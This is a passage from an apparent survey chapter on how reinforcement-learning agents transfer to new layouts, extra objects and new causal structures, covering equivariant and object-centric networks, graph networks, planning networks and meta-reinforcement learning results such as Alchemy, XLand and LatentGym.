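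The experimenter could test whether each stuck network had lost plasticity or had only failed to explore by training it to imitate solutions that a new network had found in the same rooms. If it learned them as fast as an untrained network, its weights could still change and it had lacked only the right experience, whereas much slower learning would mean it had lost plasticity.

The usual ways of restoring plasticity are less informative here. Resetting the whole network would also erase any schema it had learned. Ash and Adams's method, which shrinks all the weights and adds a little noise, preserves more of what the network has learned but also makes it less certain of its choices, so an improvement could come from either new plasticity or new exploration. Plasticity injection avoids this problem because it leaves the network's initial choices unchanged. But Juliani and Ash found that PPO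 did worse with it than with no treatment, so a failure to help here would prove little about the role of plasticity.

Testing the role of memory would require a separate comparison, in which networks are trained from the start with a record of their recent actions and the results. The decisive test would use rooms with layouts the networks had never seen, with the weights frozen. Even with the right schema, a network without a record can't average fewer than 22 attempts in these rooms. A network with both could approach the ideal player's 3.75. To show that the schema was responsible, the congruent group would also have to beat the incongruent group, preferably in rooms with more than four levers.

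## Representing objects separately so that extra ones fit

A network with a separate input for each position, like those in the lever-room experiments, has to learn about each position separately. If two levers trade places, the network has to relearn what to do with both, and if a lever appears in a position with no input, the network has no weights for it. Using the same weights for every object avoids both problems, because whatever the network learns about one lever then applies to all of them.

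### One set of weights for all the levers

Suppose a network helps a player decide which grey lever to push first in a CC room. Its input *x* has one number per lever, which is 1 if that lever has already stayed put when pushed first and 0 otherwise. It outputs a score for each lever, and the player pushes the one with the highest score.

The simplest ordinary network has a separate weight for each pairing of an input with an output:

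scoreᵢ = Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

With three levers, this makes nine weights. A fourth lever needs seven more, and practice with three levers has trained none of them. The nine old weights are also specific to lever positions, so learning that a failure of lever 1 counts in favour of lever 3 doesn't teach the network what a failure of lever 2 means for lever 1.

Another network makes do with two weights, however many levers there are:

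scoreᵢ = *a*·*x*ᵢ + *b*·Σⱼ≠ᵢ *x*ⱼ

Here *a* is the weight of a lever's own failure and *b* is the weight of a failure by any other lever. With *a* = −2 and *b* = 1, the network gives these scores:

| Situation | Input | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Three levers, first two have failed | (1, 1, 0) | (−1, −1, 2) |
| Same, with the first and third swapped | (0, 1, 1) | (2, −1, −1) |
| Four levers, first two have failed | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (−1, −1, 2, 2) |
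| Four levers, none tried yet | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

When two levers swap places, their scores swap too. Mathematicians call this property permutation equivariance:

f(*Px*) = *P* f(*x*)

Here *f* is the network and *P* is any reordering of the levers. Reordering the inputs before running the network has the same effect as reordering the scores afterwards. The network therefore doesn't need to relearn anything when the levers are reordered, and it can score a fourth lever without new weights.

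However, equivariance doesn't determine which lever has which role. At the start of a new room all the inputs are 0, so swapping two levers changes nothing and *Px* = *x*. The equation then becomes f(*x*) = *P* f(*x*), so every equivariant network, however large or well trained, must give the two levers the same score. The network can score them differently only if it has a record of earlier pushes.

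A score may also mean something different when the number of levers changes. In a CC3 room, a lever with a score of 2 must be L0, because both other levers have failed. In a CC4 room, two levers have a score of 2 after two failures, and each has an even chance of being L0. After a third failure, the last lever has a score of 3, a value that never occurred in training. Averaging the other levers' failures instead of adding them solves this problem, because the average reaches 1 only when all the others have failed, whatever the number of levers.

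Equivariance does not help if the structure changes, because the network would still apply its CC rule to the four levers of a CE4 room.

Practical networks use more information than a count of failures. Many run one small network on every pair of objects and combine the results for each object. This suits causal structure because whether lever A unlocks lever B is a relation between two levers. The weights are the same for every pair, so a network that runs on three levers, which make six ordered pairs, can also run on four, which make twelve.

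Such networks often also receive each object's coordinates, and can then learn "push the upper-left lever first" while remaining perfectly equivariant, because equivariance concerns the order in which the levers are listed, not their positions in the room. Representing objects separately makes it easier for a network to learn a rule that ignores layout, but doesn't force it to learn one.

### Schema Networks and altered Breakout

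*Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) describes an early game-playing program whose causal rules were templates that could apply to any objects. The researchers tested the program on Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks.

Kansky and colleagues' program receives the screen as a list of entities, such as parts of bricks, walls and the paddle, and learns what changes them. A template might predict an entity's next position from another entity's position and the player's action. The program fills in the template with every suitable combination of entities to produce specific rules. A rule applies when all its conditions hold, and an effect occurs if at least one rule predicts it, so the program can work backwards from a reward to the actions that would cause it. Kansky and colleagues call each rule a "schema", so their schemas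 describe single causes and effects, not the structure of a whole environment.

They compared the program with A3C, a close relative of the A2C algorithm from the lever-room experiments. Both learned a normal version of Breakout and then played altered versions without further training. These were the average scores:

| Altered game | A3C, image only | A3C, image and entities | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
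| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Group of bricks that reappears elsewhere | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

The comparison gave A3C two advantages. Its scores are averages of the best two of five training attempts, while the Schema Network's scores include all five. A3C also trained for twice as many frames.

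Balls move and bricks give rewards in the same way in all these games, so the games mostly test transfer to new layouts. The juggling game also adds two balls, which behave like the original one. None of the games tests what the program would do if a familiar rule no longer applied.

The results don't show how much of the advantage came from representing objects separately. Giving A3C information about entities clearly helped it in two of the four games, but it still did far worse than the Schema Network in all four. The Schema Network also learned a model of how the game works and planned with it, while A3C learned directly which actions to take. This difference could matter when the game changes, because knowing how a ball bounces is still useful after the bricks that A3C learned to aim at are gone. The Schema Network also relied on a separate vision system to pick out the entities, and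 it could learn only from games without randomness.

### Box-World and longer chains of locks

In *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018) built an agent that compares objects in pairs and has no explicit model or planner. Their game, Box-World, takes place in a 12 × 12-pixel room. The agent picks up a coloured key and uses it to open a box with a lock of the same colour. That box contains the key to another box, and so on until the agent reaches a gem. Each key works only once, and opening a box on a side branch ends the level.

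The relational agent used attention. From each part of the image, the network computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value (this "key" has nothing to do with the keys in the game). The weight that part *i* gives to part *j* depends on how well *i*'s query matches *j*'s key:

*w*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ/√*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₘ/√*d*)

Here *d* is the length of a key vector. The network then updates part *i* with the weighted sum of all the values, Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ. It uses the same parameters to compute the queries, keys and values for every part, so it can compare a key with a lock at any distance.

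The ordinary agent used convolutional layers instead. These also apply the same weights across the whole image, but each layer combines only neighbouring parts. The image was the same size in every level, so both agents had inputs for the extra boxes.

Both agents trained on levels with one to four boxes on the path to the gem. Zambaldi and colleagues then tested them on new kinds of levels without further training:

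| Levels | Relational agent | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels | over 98% solved | under 75% |
| 6 boxes | over 88% | 5% |
| 8 or 10 boxes | over 88% | 0% |
| Unfamiliar key-lock pairs | 97% | 13% |

The ordinary agent was already worse on the training levels, but by much less than on the longer chains. The result for unfamiliar pairs is striking because these pairs had appeared in training only on side branches, where opening the lock brought a penalty and ended the level. To reach the gem in the test, the agent had to use a combination that had never earned it a reward.

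The researchers found that one set of attention weights linked keys mostly to the locks they could open. The agent seems to have learned something like "a key opens the lock of its colour" and applied it to each new box.

Box-World is easier than a lever room in one important respect, because every lock shows what opens it. The relational agent succeeded with more components and new combinations of them, but it didn't have to discover hidden roles.

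Zambaldi and colleagues also tried adding components in the strategy game StarCraft II. Their agents learned to collect minerals with two soldiers and then had to control five. The best relational agent did better than the ordinary ones, but results varied widely between training runs and the advantage shrank in larger networks.

In *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ke, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) designed a world where heavier blocks can push lighter ones, but not the other way round. In one version, darker blocks are heavier, so an agent that knows this can tell from a new block's shade what it will push. In the other, colour gives no clue to weight, so the agent has to push a new block against others to find out.

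Networks that represented objects separately predicted events in this world better than networks that didn't, including in tests with unfamiliar conditions. But on a measure of prediction ten steps ahead, the best kind of network scored over 90 with three objects and only 50 with five. In a second world, where changing one block's colour could affect other blocks, Ke and colleagues found long causal chains much harder to learn than effects that stopped after one step.

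### Training on small planning problems

In automated planning, a program usually receives the rules of its domain in advance. A delivery program, for example, might receive the general action "move from one place to another" and a list of places and goods that changes from problem to problem. Researchers can therefore test whether a network's strategy extends to more objects without also testing whether it can discover the rules.

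In *Action Schema Networks*, Toyer, Trevizan and colleagues (2017) shared weights between the parts of a network that represent the same general action. Every possible move between two places has its own small module, but all the move modules use the same weights. Layers of action modules alternate with layers for facts, such as "the vehicle is at home", and each action module connects only to the facts it depends on or affects. When several actions of the same kind affect one fact, the network keeps only the largest signals, so it doesn't matter how many actions there are.

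The network learned by imitating a conventional planner on small problems. In one domain, a car crosses a triangular map of connected places, with a 50% chance of a flat tyre on each move. The safest route is the longest one, along the outer edge, because the spare tyres are there. Toyer and colleagues trained the network on triangles with at most 28 places. It then reached the goal in all 30 runs of every larger problem, including triangles with 861 places.

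The follow-up paper *ASNets* (2019) attributes such successes to a simple "trick" in each domain that the network can learn from small problems. For example, following the outer edge works in a triangle of any size. The paper also warns that the planner's strategy on small problems may not work on larger ones, in which case the network would learn to imitate a strategy that fails as problems grow.

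The number of layers is another limit, because if information travels one step per layer, a network with few layers can't connect the two ends of a long chain. One domain required a driver to pay at toll booths on the way to a customer but not on the way back. Without extra hints, the network didn't succeed in every run. Toyer and colleagues suspect that it couldn't determine which direction led to the customer when the driver was in the middle of a long row of booths.

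They solved this by adding hints from a standard planning method about which actions were likely to be necessary. The hints also helped with stacking blocks. After training on five to nine blocks, the network with hints solved all 60 additional problems with 10 to 35 blocks, while the network without them failed some. Equivariance let the network accept more blocks, but the network also needed information from beyond the reach of its layers.

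### What graph networks cannot tell apart

Graph networks represent objects as points and their relations as lines, and objects exchange information along the lines. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2022), in *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs*, use such a network to estimate how far a state *s* is from the goal:

V(*s*) = F(φ(*o*₁), …, φ(*o*ₙ))

The network applies the same function φ to every object *o* and then combines the results with F, so the formula works for any number of objects.

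For example, suppose the goal is to clear everything off one block, leaving the robot's gripper empty. Let *n* be the number of blocks above it, and let *H* be 1 if the gripper is holding a block and 0 if not. The robot can solve every such problem by always choosing an action that lowers V = 2*n* + *H*. With three blocks on top, V starts at 6. Picking up the top block lowers it to 5, and putting that block on the table lowers it to 4, so the robot finishes in six moves. The same formula works with 30 blocks on top, where V starts at 60. The network can represent this formula if φ marks the blocks above the target and F counts them.

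But graph networks of this kind can't detect some differences between diagrams. Suppose every object starts with the same colour, then repeatedly gets a new one based on its own colour and its neighbours' colours. If two diagrams always have the same number of objects of each colour, an ordinary graph network can't tell them apart. For example, it can't distinguish six objects in a single ring from six in two separate triangles. Every object in both diagrams has exactly two neighbours, so all the objects always have the same colour.

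More training can't overcome this limit. In logical terms, according to Ståhlberg and colleagues, these networks can distinguish only what formulas with two variables and counting can distinguish. Their earlier study, *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks* (2021), tested this prediction. The networks learned strategies that worked for problems of any size where two variables were enough, but not where the best strategy needed three. One domain that needed three had several rovers, each with its own map, so finding the nearest suitable rover meant keeping track of a rover and two places at once.

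One way to extend what the networks can distinguish is to supply derived facts, such as "A is somewhere above B" in addition to "A is directly on B". In 2022, Ståhlberg and colleagues found that such facts let the networks solve domains that otherwise needed more expressive ones. Another way, discussed in *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains* (2024), is to use groups of objects as the points of the graph. The computation required grows quickly, because ten objects make 100 ordered pairs and 1,000 ordered triples if an object may appear more than once.

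### The Game of Hidden Rules

Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules*, studied a game whose rule is hidden and can change between tasks. Nine objects, each with one of four colours and one of four shapes, lie on a 6 × 6 board with a bucket at each corner. The agent chooses an object and a bucket, and the game accepts or refuses the move. One rule might assign each colour to its own bucket, while another might require the agent to use the buckets in clockwise order.

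The researchers trained two agents with the same algorithm and the same type of attention-based network. They differed in how they represented the board:

- The **feature-centric** agent receives a map of the board. Each square has eight inputs, one for each colour and shape, which makes 288 in all. A red square turns on the "red" and "square" inputs at its location. The agent chooses among 144 actions, one for each combination of a board square and a bucket.
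- The **object-centric** agent receives a list of nine objects, each with its colour, shape, row and column. It chooses among 36 actions, one for each combination of an object and a bucket.

Both agents also receive the last six successful board states and moves. The object-centric network isn't strictly equivariant, because it has information about each object's numbered place in the list.

Mathew and colleagues measured the cost of learning a rule by the number of moves an agent made before its first long run of correct ones. These are the medians for agents that started from scratch:

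| Rule | Feature-centric | Object-centric |
|---|---|---|
| Put each object in the nearest bucket | 273 | 667 |
| Remove objects in reading order | 1,071 | 689 |
| Put each colour in its own bucket | 9,527 | 565 |
| Use the buckets in clockwise order | 32,638 | 738 |

The map works well when the correct bucket depends on location. But the feature-centric agent has separate inputs for red in each of the 36 squares, which probably explains why it took about 17 times as many moves as the object-centric agent to learn the colour rule.

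#### New positions and more objects

The researchers trained the feature-centric agent with objects on only half the squares, arranged like the white squares of a chessboard, and then let objects appear anywhere. Its error rate was typically 25–35% on familiar squares and commonly 55–75% once objects could also appear on unfamiliar ones. For the rules that depended on quadrants of the board, the error rate exceeded 80%, which is worse than choosing a bucket at random. The agent may have repeated the same mistakes, because its record contains only accepted moves and a refused move therefore leaves its input unchanged.

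Half of the agent's 144 actions involved squares that had always been empty in training, so the agent had never learned when to take those actions. Representing objects separately should remove this obstacle.

Mathew and colleagues tested the object-centric agent by increasing the number of objects from nine to 16. Its errors rose only modestly for rules that sent colours or shapes to particular buckets, but often much more for rules about order. An object's colour determines its bucket however many other objects there are, while finding the next object in a sequence requires comparing it with all the others. The researchers don't explain how the network, which has 36 actions, handled the 64 combinations of 16 objects and four buckets.

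The two tests can't show which agent generalises better, because neither agent took the other's test. The object-centric agent also receives coordinates, so it too could have learned habits tied to particular places.

#### Learning one rule after another

To measure transfer, Mathew and colleagues trained an agent on one rule and then on another. They divided the cost of learning the second rule by the cost of learning it from scratch:

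T = moves needed after the earlier rule / moves needed from scratch

A value below 1 means positive transfer, and a value above 1 means negative transfer. For each pair of rules, the researchers started from five trained networks and ran each one three times on the new rule.

Training on rules about bucket order helped the object-centric agent learn other rules of that kind, and training on colour or shape rules helped it learn other rules about colour or shape. Training on bucket order often made colour and shape rules harder to learn, and vice versa. These results resemble a gap between congruent and incongruent transfer, although the number of components stays the same here.

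The feature-centric agent was much less consistent. Related rules sometimes helped, and the two shape rules helped each other strongly. But the effect of the clockwise rule depended on which trained network the researchers started from. Some networks that had already learned it took longer to relearn it than untrained networks took to learn it. Training on rules about quadrants made the clockwise rule much harder to learn.

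Mathew and colleagues consider the harm from transfer between different rules better evidence that the feature-centric agent learned some abstraction than the benefit from transfer between similar rules. General practice alone could explain the benefit, but the harm suggests that something the agent learned about one rule interfered with another.

The knowledge an agent carries over need not be abstract. After learning to put objects in the nearest bucket, an agent might keep sending objects from the upper left to the upper-left bucket. This habit would cause many mistakes under the clockwise rule even if the agent had no general concept of either rule. A network may also have trouble relearning the clockwise rule because it has lost plasticity, the ability to keep learning, even if nothing it learned earlier conflicts with that rule.

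The object-centric agent provides better evidence because its training helped with some rules and harmed others. A general loss of plasticity would have made related rules harder too. The help also suggests that the agent learned more than the correct moves, because related rules often require different ones. Judging by their names, the two colour rules never send the same colour to the same bucket, and the clockwise and counterclockwise rules differ on which bucket comes next. An agent that had stored only the moves for one rule would have had to unlearn them to follow the other.

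The agent may instead have carried over an overhypothesis, a belief about what kind of rule to expect, such as "colour decides the bucket" or "the next bucket depends on the last one". A more modest explanation is that its network had learned to pick out colours or recent moves and could reuse those signals. Both explanations involve more than memorised solutions, but the second doesn't require a belief about the kind of rule.

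#### Combining two rules

In some experiments, an agent learned two simple rules and then a rule that combined them. One combined rule was to remove objects in reading order and put each in the nearest bucket. After learning both parts, in either order, the object-centric agent needed only about a fifth of the effort it took to learn the combined rule from scratch, while the feature-centric agent gained little from learning the parts first.

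The other combined rule required putting each colour in the correct bucket and using the buckets in clockwise order. Learning both parts first roughly halved the training the object-centric agent needed. Learning only the colour part first also helped, but learning only the clockwise part increased the training needed by more than 70%. Learning two unrelated rules first sometimes more than tripled it, while the feature-centric agent generally needed 20% to 80% more training after learning two unrelated rules.

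Mathew and colleagues conclude that transfer is stronger in both directions for the object-centric agent, but one of their results is an exception. After learning only the colour part, the feature-centric agent needed 13% of the moves it needed from scratch. The object-centric agent made a smaller proportional saving on this rule, even after learning both parts.

The ratio can also mislead readers about which agent learns faster. If earlier training tripled the number of moves the object-centric agent needed to learn the simple clockwise rule, it would need about 2,200, still far fewer than the 32,638 the feature-centric agent needs from scratch.

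Mathew and colleagues describe all this work as exploratory. They made hundreds of comparisons, many based on only a few independent training runs, so some differences between individual pairs of rules may be due to chance. The consistent pattern across families of rules is more convincing than any single ratio.

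## Training on many structures so that memory does the adapting

Sharing weights lets a network accept an extra lever, but the network must also store the results of its earlier pushes to work out which lever goes first. Meta-reinforcement learning trains a network to use its memory this way. The network trains on many tasks from one family, and then the experimenter freezes its weights and gives it a new task. Because the weights no longer change, any improvement during the new task must come from what the network has stored in memory about it.

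Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, describe this as one loop of learning inside another. The outer loop is ordinary training by reward, which slowly changes the weights over many tasks. The inner loop is the change in the network's memory during a single task, and it continues after the outer loop has stopped. Many recent papers speak of in-context reinforcement learning, since the agent adapts to its "context", the record of its own actions and their results. (MAML, one of the algorithms tested in the lever rooms, adapts by changing its weights instead.)

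### The two loops in a family of lever rooms

Suppose an experimenter wants to train a network in this way on four-lever rooms. Training repeats these steps:

1. A program picks a room at random by choosing CC4 or CE4, the positions of the four grey levers, and which of them is L0.
2. The network plays up to 30 attempts in the room. At each step it receives the state of the room, its previous action and the reward for that action. It keeps its memory from one attempt to the next.
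3. The program wipes the network's memory and picks another room.
4. After a batch of rooms, training adjusts the weights to increase the total reward per room.

The total covers all the attempts in a room, so training can favour a push that earns nothing itself but reveals which lever is L0.

Four grey levers can be placed in seven positions in 35 ways. Eight rooms share each placement and look identical, because the room can have either structure and any of the four levers can be L0. The family therefore has 280 rooms but only 35 starting pictures. If all 280 rooms are used in training, a network can no longer recognise each room on sight, as the networks of Edmonds and colleagues usually could. A network without memory needs at least 22 attempts on average, while one that makes ideal use of its memory needs 3.875.

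In principle, a network could still memorise all 280 rooms and use its memory to rule out the seven that don't fit. It would then play as well as a network that had learned the rule, so the experimenter has to keep some rooms out of training to tell the two apart.

Memorising becomes less practical as the family of rooms grows. With 20 positions instead of seven, there are 38,760 four-lever rooms, but the procedure for finding L0 stays the same length. Information about one room helps only when that room comes up again, while a better procedure helps in every room. A network that already has the procedure also gains little from memorising, because even recognising a room on sight would save it less than one attempt.

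*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) studies transformers, networks that use attention to look back over their input, on simple prediction tasks such as predicting draws from urns. Transformers trained on few tasks behaved like a predictor that had memorised those tasks, while those trained on many behaved like one that had learned the general method.

A network trained by the four steps above wouldn't behave like the people in the lever rooms. Wiping its memory after each room erases any record that the recent rooms were all CC, so it starts every room with the same expectation, which depends on the mixture of rooms in training. To learn to carry information about structure from room to room, it would have to train on series of rooms that mostly share a structure and keep its memory throughout each series.

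### Unseen causal diagrams

Dasgupta and colleagues tested whether such training could teach a recurrent network to experiment and to reason about causes. Each task had five variables, with ten possible arrows from cause to effect. Each arrow could be absent, positive or negative, so there were 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible diagrams. The agent could observe only four of the variables. In the main version of the task, it had four steps to set a variable to 5 and watch the others change. The program then set one variable to −5, and the agent had to pick the variable that would now be highest. Its reward was the value of the variable it picked.

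The researchers kept 12 diagrams and all their relabelled versions out of training, 408 diagrams in total, so the tests required the agent to deal with a new structure. A training diagram with its variables relabelled would have tested only transfer to a new layout.

Choosing at random would earn −1.25 on average, and just avoiding the variable the program had set would earn about 0. An agent without memory earned 0.08, so it had learned little more than to avoid that variable. The agents with memory learned to choose useful experiments and earned significantly more than agents that experimented at random. Being able to set variables helped most when a hidden variable affected several others, because correlations are then misleading (p = 10⁻⁵ compared with agents that could only observe).

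However, the 408 test diagrams made up only 0.7% of the family. Each diagram has 20 close neighbours that differ from it by one arrow, and almost all of a test diagram's neighbours were available in training. The agents could therefore handle new structures that closely resembled familiar ones. The experiment didn't test extra components either. Dasgupta and colleagues found similar results with six variables, but in a separate experiment, not by moving agents from five variables to six.

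### Rewired lights

In *Causal Induction from Visual Observations for Goal Directed Tasks* (2019), Nair, Zhu and colleagues studied how many training structures an agent needs. They simulated a house with five or seven switches and the same number of lights. The agent first received images of what happened when a simple program pressed the switches, then had to produce a given lighting pattern. In one type of house, each switch controlled one light. In a second, one switch could control several lights (a common cause), and in a third, several switches could control the same light (a common effect). In a fourth, a master switch had to be on before the others did anything, like the first lever in a CC room.

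Their main system replaced general-purpose memory with an explicit diagram. One network learned from labelled examples to work out which switch controlled which light, and another used the resulting diagram to choose actions. With five switches and only 50 training wirings, the system reached the goal in these shares of trials with unseen wirings:

| Wiring | Success |
|---|---|
| One switch to one light | 100% |
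| One switch to several lights | 95% |
| Several switches to one light | 94% |
| Master switch | 98% |

Nair and colleagues varied the number of training wirings from 10 to 500. The network that drew the diagrams had its largest advantage over simpler designs when there were few training wirings. They suggest that it learned a general procedure because it updated one part of the diagram after each observation, whatever the rest looked like. A network that had to keep everything in its memory, like Dasgupta and colleagues' network, usually did much worse than the full system on unseen wirings.

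The first result in the table is the least demanding. Five switches and five lights allow only 120 one-to-one wirings, so 50 wirings are over 40% of the total. All 120 also share one structure and differ only in which switch controls which light. If a switch can control several lights and each light has one switch, there are 3,125 wirings, many with different structures. The 95% success rate on these wirings is better evidence that the system can adapt to new structures. However, the number of switches stayed the same, and Nair and colleagues report no test of transfer from one-to-many to many-to-one wiring, the nearest equivalent of incongruent transfer.

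### Alchemy, where variety was not enough

In *Alchemy*, Wang, King and colleagues (2021) built a game in which agents trained on a large family of structures did not learn what the structures had in common. The player dips stones in potions to make the stones more valuable. A potion might change a stone's colour, size or shape, and the effects depend on a hidden "chemistry", which stays the same for ten rounds and then changes. There are 167,424 chemistries, but some principles hold in all of them. For example, red and green potions always have opposite effects, so a player who knows this can learn what both do by trying one.

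Wang and colleagues trained two strong agents with memory, IMPALA and VMPO, and tested them with frozen weights. They compared the scores with those of a program that used potions at random until a stone reached its top value, and with an ideal observer that knew the principles and kept track of every chemistry still possible:

| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random potions | 145.7 |
| IMPALA | 140.2 |
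| VMPO | 156.2 |
| VMPO with symbolic input | 155.4 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |

The symbolic version replaces the 3D images with a list of the stones' and potions' features, and the agent no longer has to move around. VMPO did no better with it, so neither vision nor movement explains the failure. Too little practice probably doesn't explain it either, because VMPO played a billion symbolic games, almost 6,000 for each possible chemistry.

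VMPO's actions revealed enough to identify much of the chemistry, but it didn't use this information. The ideal observer needed fewer potions in the last round than in the first, while VMPO did not. A model that ignored the opposite pairs also fitted VMPO's choices better than one that used them. When the researchers told VMPO the current chemistry in the symbolic game, its score rose almost to that of the ideal observer, so it could use a chemistry it was given but had not learned to infer one.

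VMPO's score in the symbolic game came close to the ideal observer's when the network was also trained to predict how many stones and potions of each kind were present. This extra task did not reveal the chemistry during the test. The input already contained these features, so the task probably helped the network represent them in a usable form. *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also reports significant improvements in symbolic Alchemy, with an agent that learns a model of the game and plans with it.

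A new chemistry always changes what the potions do or how the stones look, and it can remove some of the possible transformations. Alchemy therefore combines transfer to new layouts with changes in structure. It adds no components, since every round has three stones and twelve potions.

### Billions of tasks in XLand

A larger and richer family of tasks produced much better results two years later. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), Bauer, Baumli and colleagues at DeepMind trained an agent called AdA in XLand, a simulated 3D world. Each task combines a landscape, a goal and rules about objects. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. In some tasks the rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment. It gets several tries at a task and keeps its memory between them.

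With its weights frozen, AdA improved over successive tries on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players.

Bauer and colleagues also compared two pools of training tasks, one with 200 million tasks (from 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games) and one with 25 billion (from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games). Agents trained on the large pool adapted better, particularly on the tasks where scores were lowest, and the larger of two networks gained more from the extra tasks. The main agent can't have memorised the large pool, because it trained for 100 billion steps and each try lasted at least 75 steps, so it practised on at most about 5% of the tasks.

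Besides the number of tasks, the choice of tasks and the type of memory affected how well agents adapted. Agents adapted much better when training focused on tasks at the edge of their abilities than when it picked tasks at random. Attention-based memory also worked much better than an ordinary recurrent network. Each comparison used one training run per condition, although the researchers had found little variation between runs.

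The XLand tests change layout, objects and rules together, so they include both new layouts and new structures. But the large pool had more of everything, so the comparison can't show which kind of variety helped.

### Varying layouts and structures separately

*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) separated these kinds of variety in a game called Banyan. The agent moves around a grid, gathers objects and combines them into a goal object. The experimenter can change the layout, the objects in the recipe, or the recipe's shape, meaning which steps depend on which. In the terms used for the lever rooms, the layout and the objects are surface, and the recipe's shape is structure.

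Unlike AdA, the Banyan agents kept updating their weights after the tasks changed. The researchers measured the "transfer gap", the agent's success at the start of the new tasks minus its success at the end of the old ones. More variety in training brought the gap close to zero for all three kinds of change. An agent with a gap of zero starts the new tasks at the level it had reached on the old ones, which may still be low. More recipe shapes also helped the agents retain or improve their performance on the old tasks, while more layouts or objects had no visible effect on it.

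When the tasks kept changing, too much variety limited the agents' improvement on new ones. In one experiment, agents went through ten sets of tasks in succession. With 16 layouts and 16 recipe shapes in each set, success rose from about 69% at the end of the first set to 94% at the end of the tenth. With 256 of each, it rose only from about 79% on the third set to 81% on the tenth. Yet by the end, these agents' success on the first set had risen from 77% to 93% without further practice on it.

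Seth and colleagues suggest that the agents kept refining what all the sets had in common and became worse at learning what was specific to each. Larger networks, a transformer and a method for preserving plasticity did not solve the problem. An experimenter who plans to freeze the weights may therefore want more variety than one who plans to keep training the agent.

### How far recent agents adapt

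Many tests of in-context reinforcement learning change the environment only mildly. In one test from *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026), an agent must find an unmarked goal square in a room of 100 squares. It trains with 80 of the squares as goals and is tested on the other 20. The room's rules stay the same, so this is new-layout transfer.

*Reward Is Enough* (2025) cites an experiment in which agents learned to choose between options with different chances of reward. They still improved when the best options were the opposite of those in training. According to the paper, the agents therefore can't have relied on memorised tasks. But the reversal only gives familiar roles to different options, so it is a much milder change than the one from CC to CE.

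Results also vary greatly between domains. *Vintix II* (2026) reports an agent's scores on test tasks in ten domains, with a score near 1 being high. The agent scored 1.00 with the simulated robots of MuJoCo and 0.98 in an industrial control task, but only 0.23 in the physics game Kinetix and 0.14 in Meta-World, where a robot arm handles objects. When the agent received recorded data from a Meta-World task instead of exploring for itself, its score rose to 0.69. In Meta-World, it seems to have had more trouble collecting useful experience than using it, the opposite of VMPO's problem in Alchemy.

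Language models allow a wider test because the same model can read the rules of very different games. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains a model on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack and tests it on others, such as Mastermind and maze navigation.

Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026), in *LatentGym*, compared new hidden rules with new games. They trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, on series of ten games that shared a hidden regularity. In number guessing, for instance, the answer might always come from the same few numbers. The model's weights stayed fixed during a series, so it had to discover the regularity from earlier games. The table gives its total reward over ten games in two tests, each with its own baseline:

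| Game | Familiar game, new regularity: before training | After training | Game absent from training: before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 2.82 | 6.11 | 2.97 | 3.57 |
| Hangman | 5.54 | 6.84 | 4.68 | 5.65 |
| Word Ladder | 7.42 | 9.35 | 4.58 | 5.15 |
| Secretary | 4.33 | 4.31 | 4.76 | 4.84 |

In Word Ladder the player changes one word into another step by step, and in Secretary the player decides when to accept a candidate. The average improvement in familiar games, including Mastermind and Wordle, was 55%. Training on isolated games gave about 20%, so most of the benefit seems to have come from practice with whole series of games.

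The trained model improved by an average of 14% in games absent from training, but better adaptation may not account for all of that gain. In number guessing, its total was 20% higher than before training, but its reward fell by 9% from the first game of the series to the last. A model that had discovered the recurring numbers should have improved over the series. The model had trained on only three other games, and a wider selection might have helped it more.

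### What the training family leaves out

The Bayesian learner in the lever rooms could consider only the structures its programmers gave it. A meta-trained network has no preset list of structures, but its training tasks limit it in a similar way. *ICR-RL* (2025) gives the example of OmniRL, a transformer trained on a vast number of randomly generated decision problems. All of these problems were discrete, and OmniRL can work only in discrete environments.

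Adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't remove the limit. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) distinguishes the number of training tasks from how widely they are spread. Each task was a linear function, which can be pictured as a direction from the centre of a sphere. Transformers trained on a narrow range of directions learned a method that failed outside that range. Once the range extended to about 120 degrees from its midpoint, they learned a method that worked even for directions almost opposite the midpoint. A million CC rooms would still cover only a narrow range of tasks.

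AdA had gaps of this kind despite training on billions of tasks. It failed a task that people could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations were extremely rare in training. The number of tries per task in training also limited how long AdA kept improving. After training with up to six tries, it stopped improving beyond 13. After training with up to 24, it kept improving for many more tries, especially with a longer memory.

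Training may not prepare a network for rare structures. Suppose that one training room in 100 is CE4 and the rest are CC4. A network that always assumes CC would use all 30 attempts in the CE4 room, about 26 more than necessary, but this adds only 0.26 attempts per room to the average. If one room in 10,000 is CE4, it adds only 0.0026, so correcting the mistake would barely improve the network's average performance in training.

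If every training room is CC, training does not reward the network for adapting to different structures. Training never includes a case where two levers move but the door stays locked, which is the sign of a CE room, so the network does not learn to respond by trying the levers in the other order.

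## Noticing that the rule itself has changed

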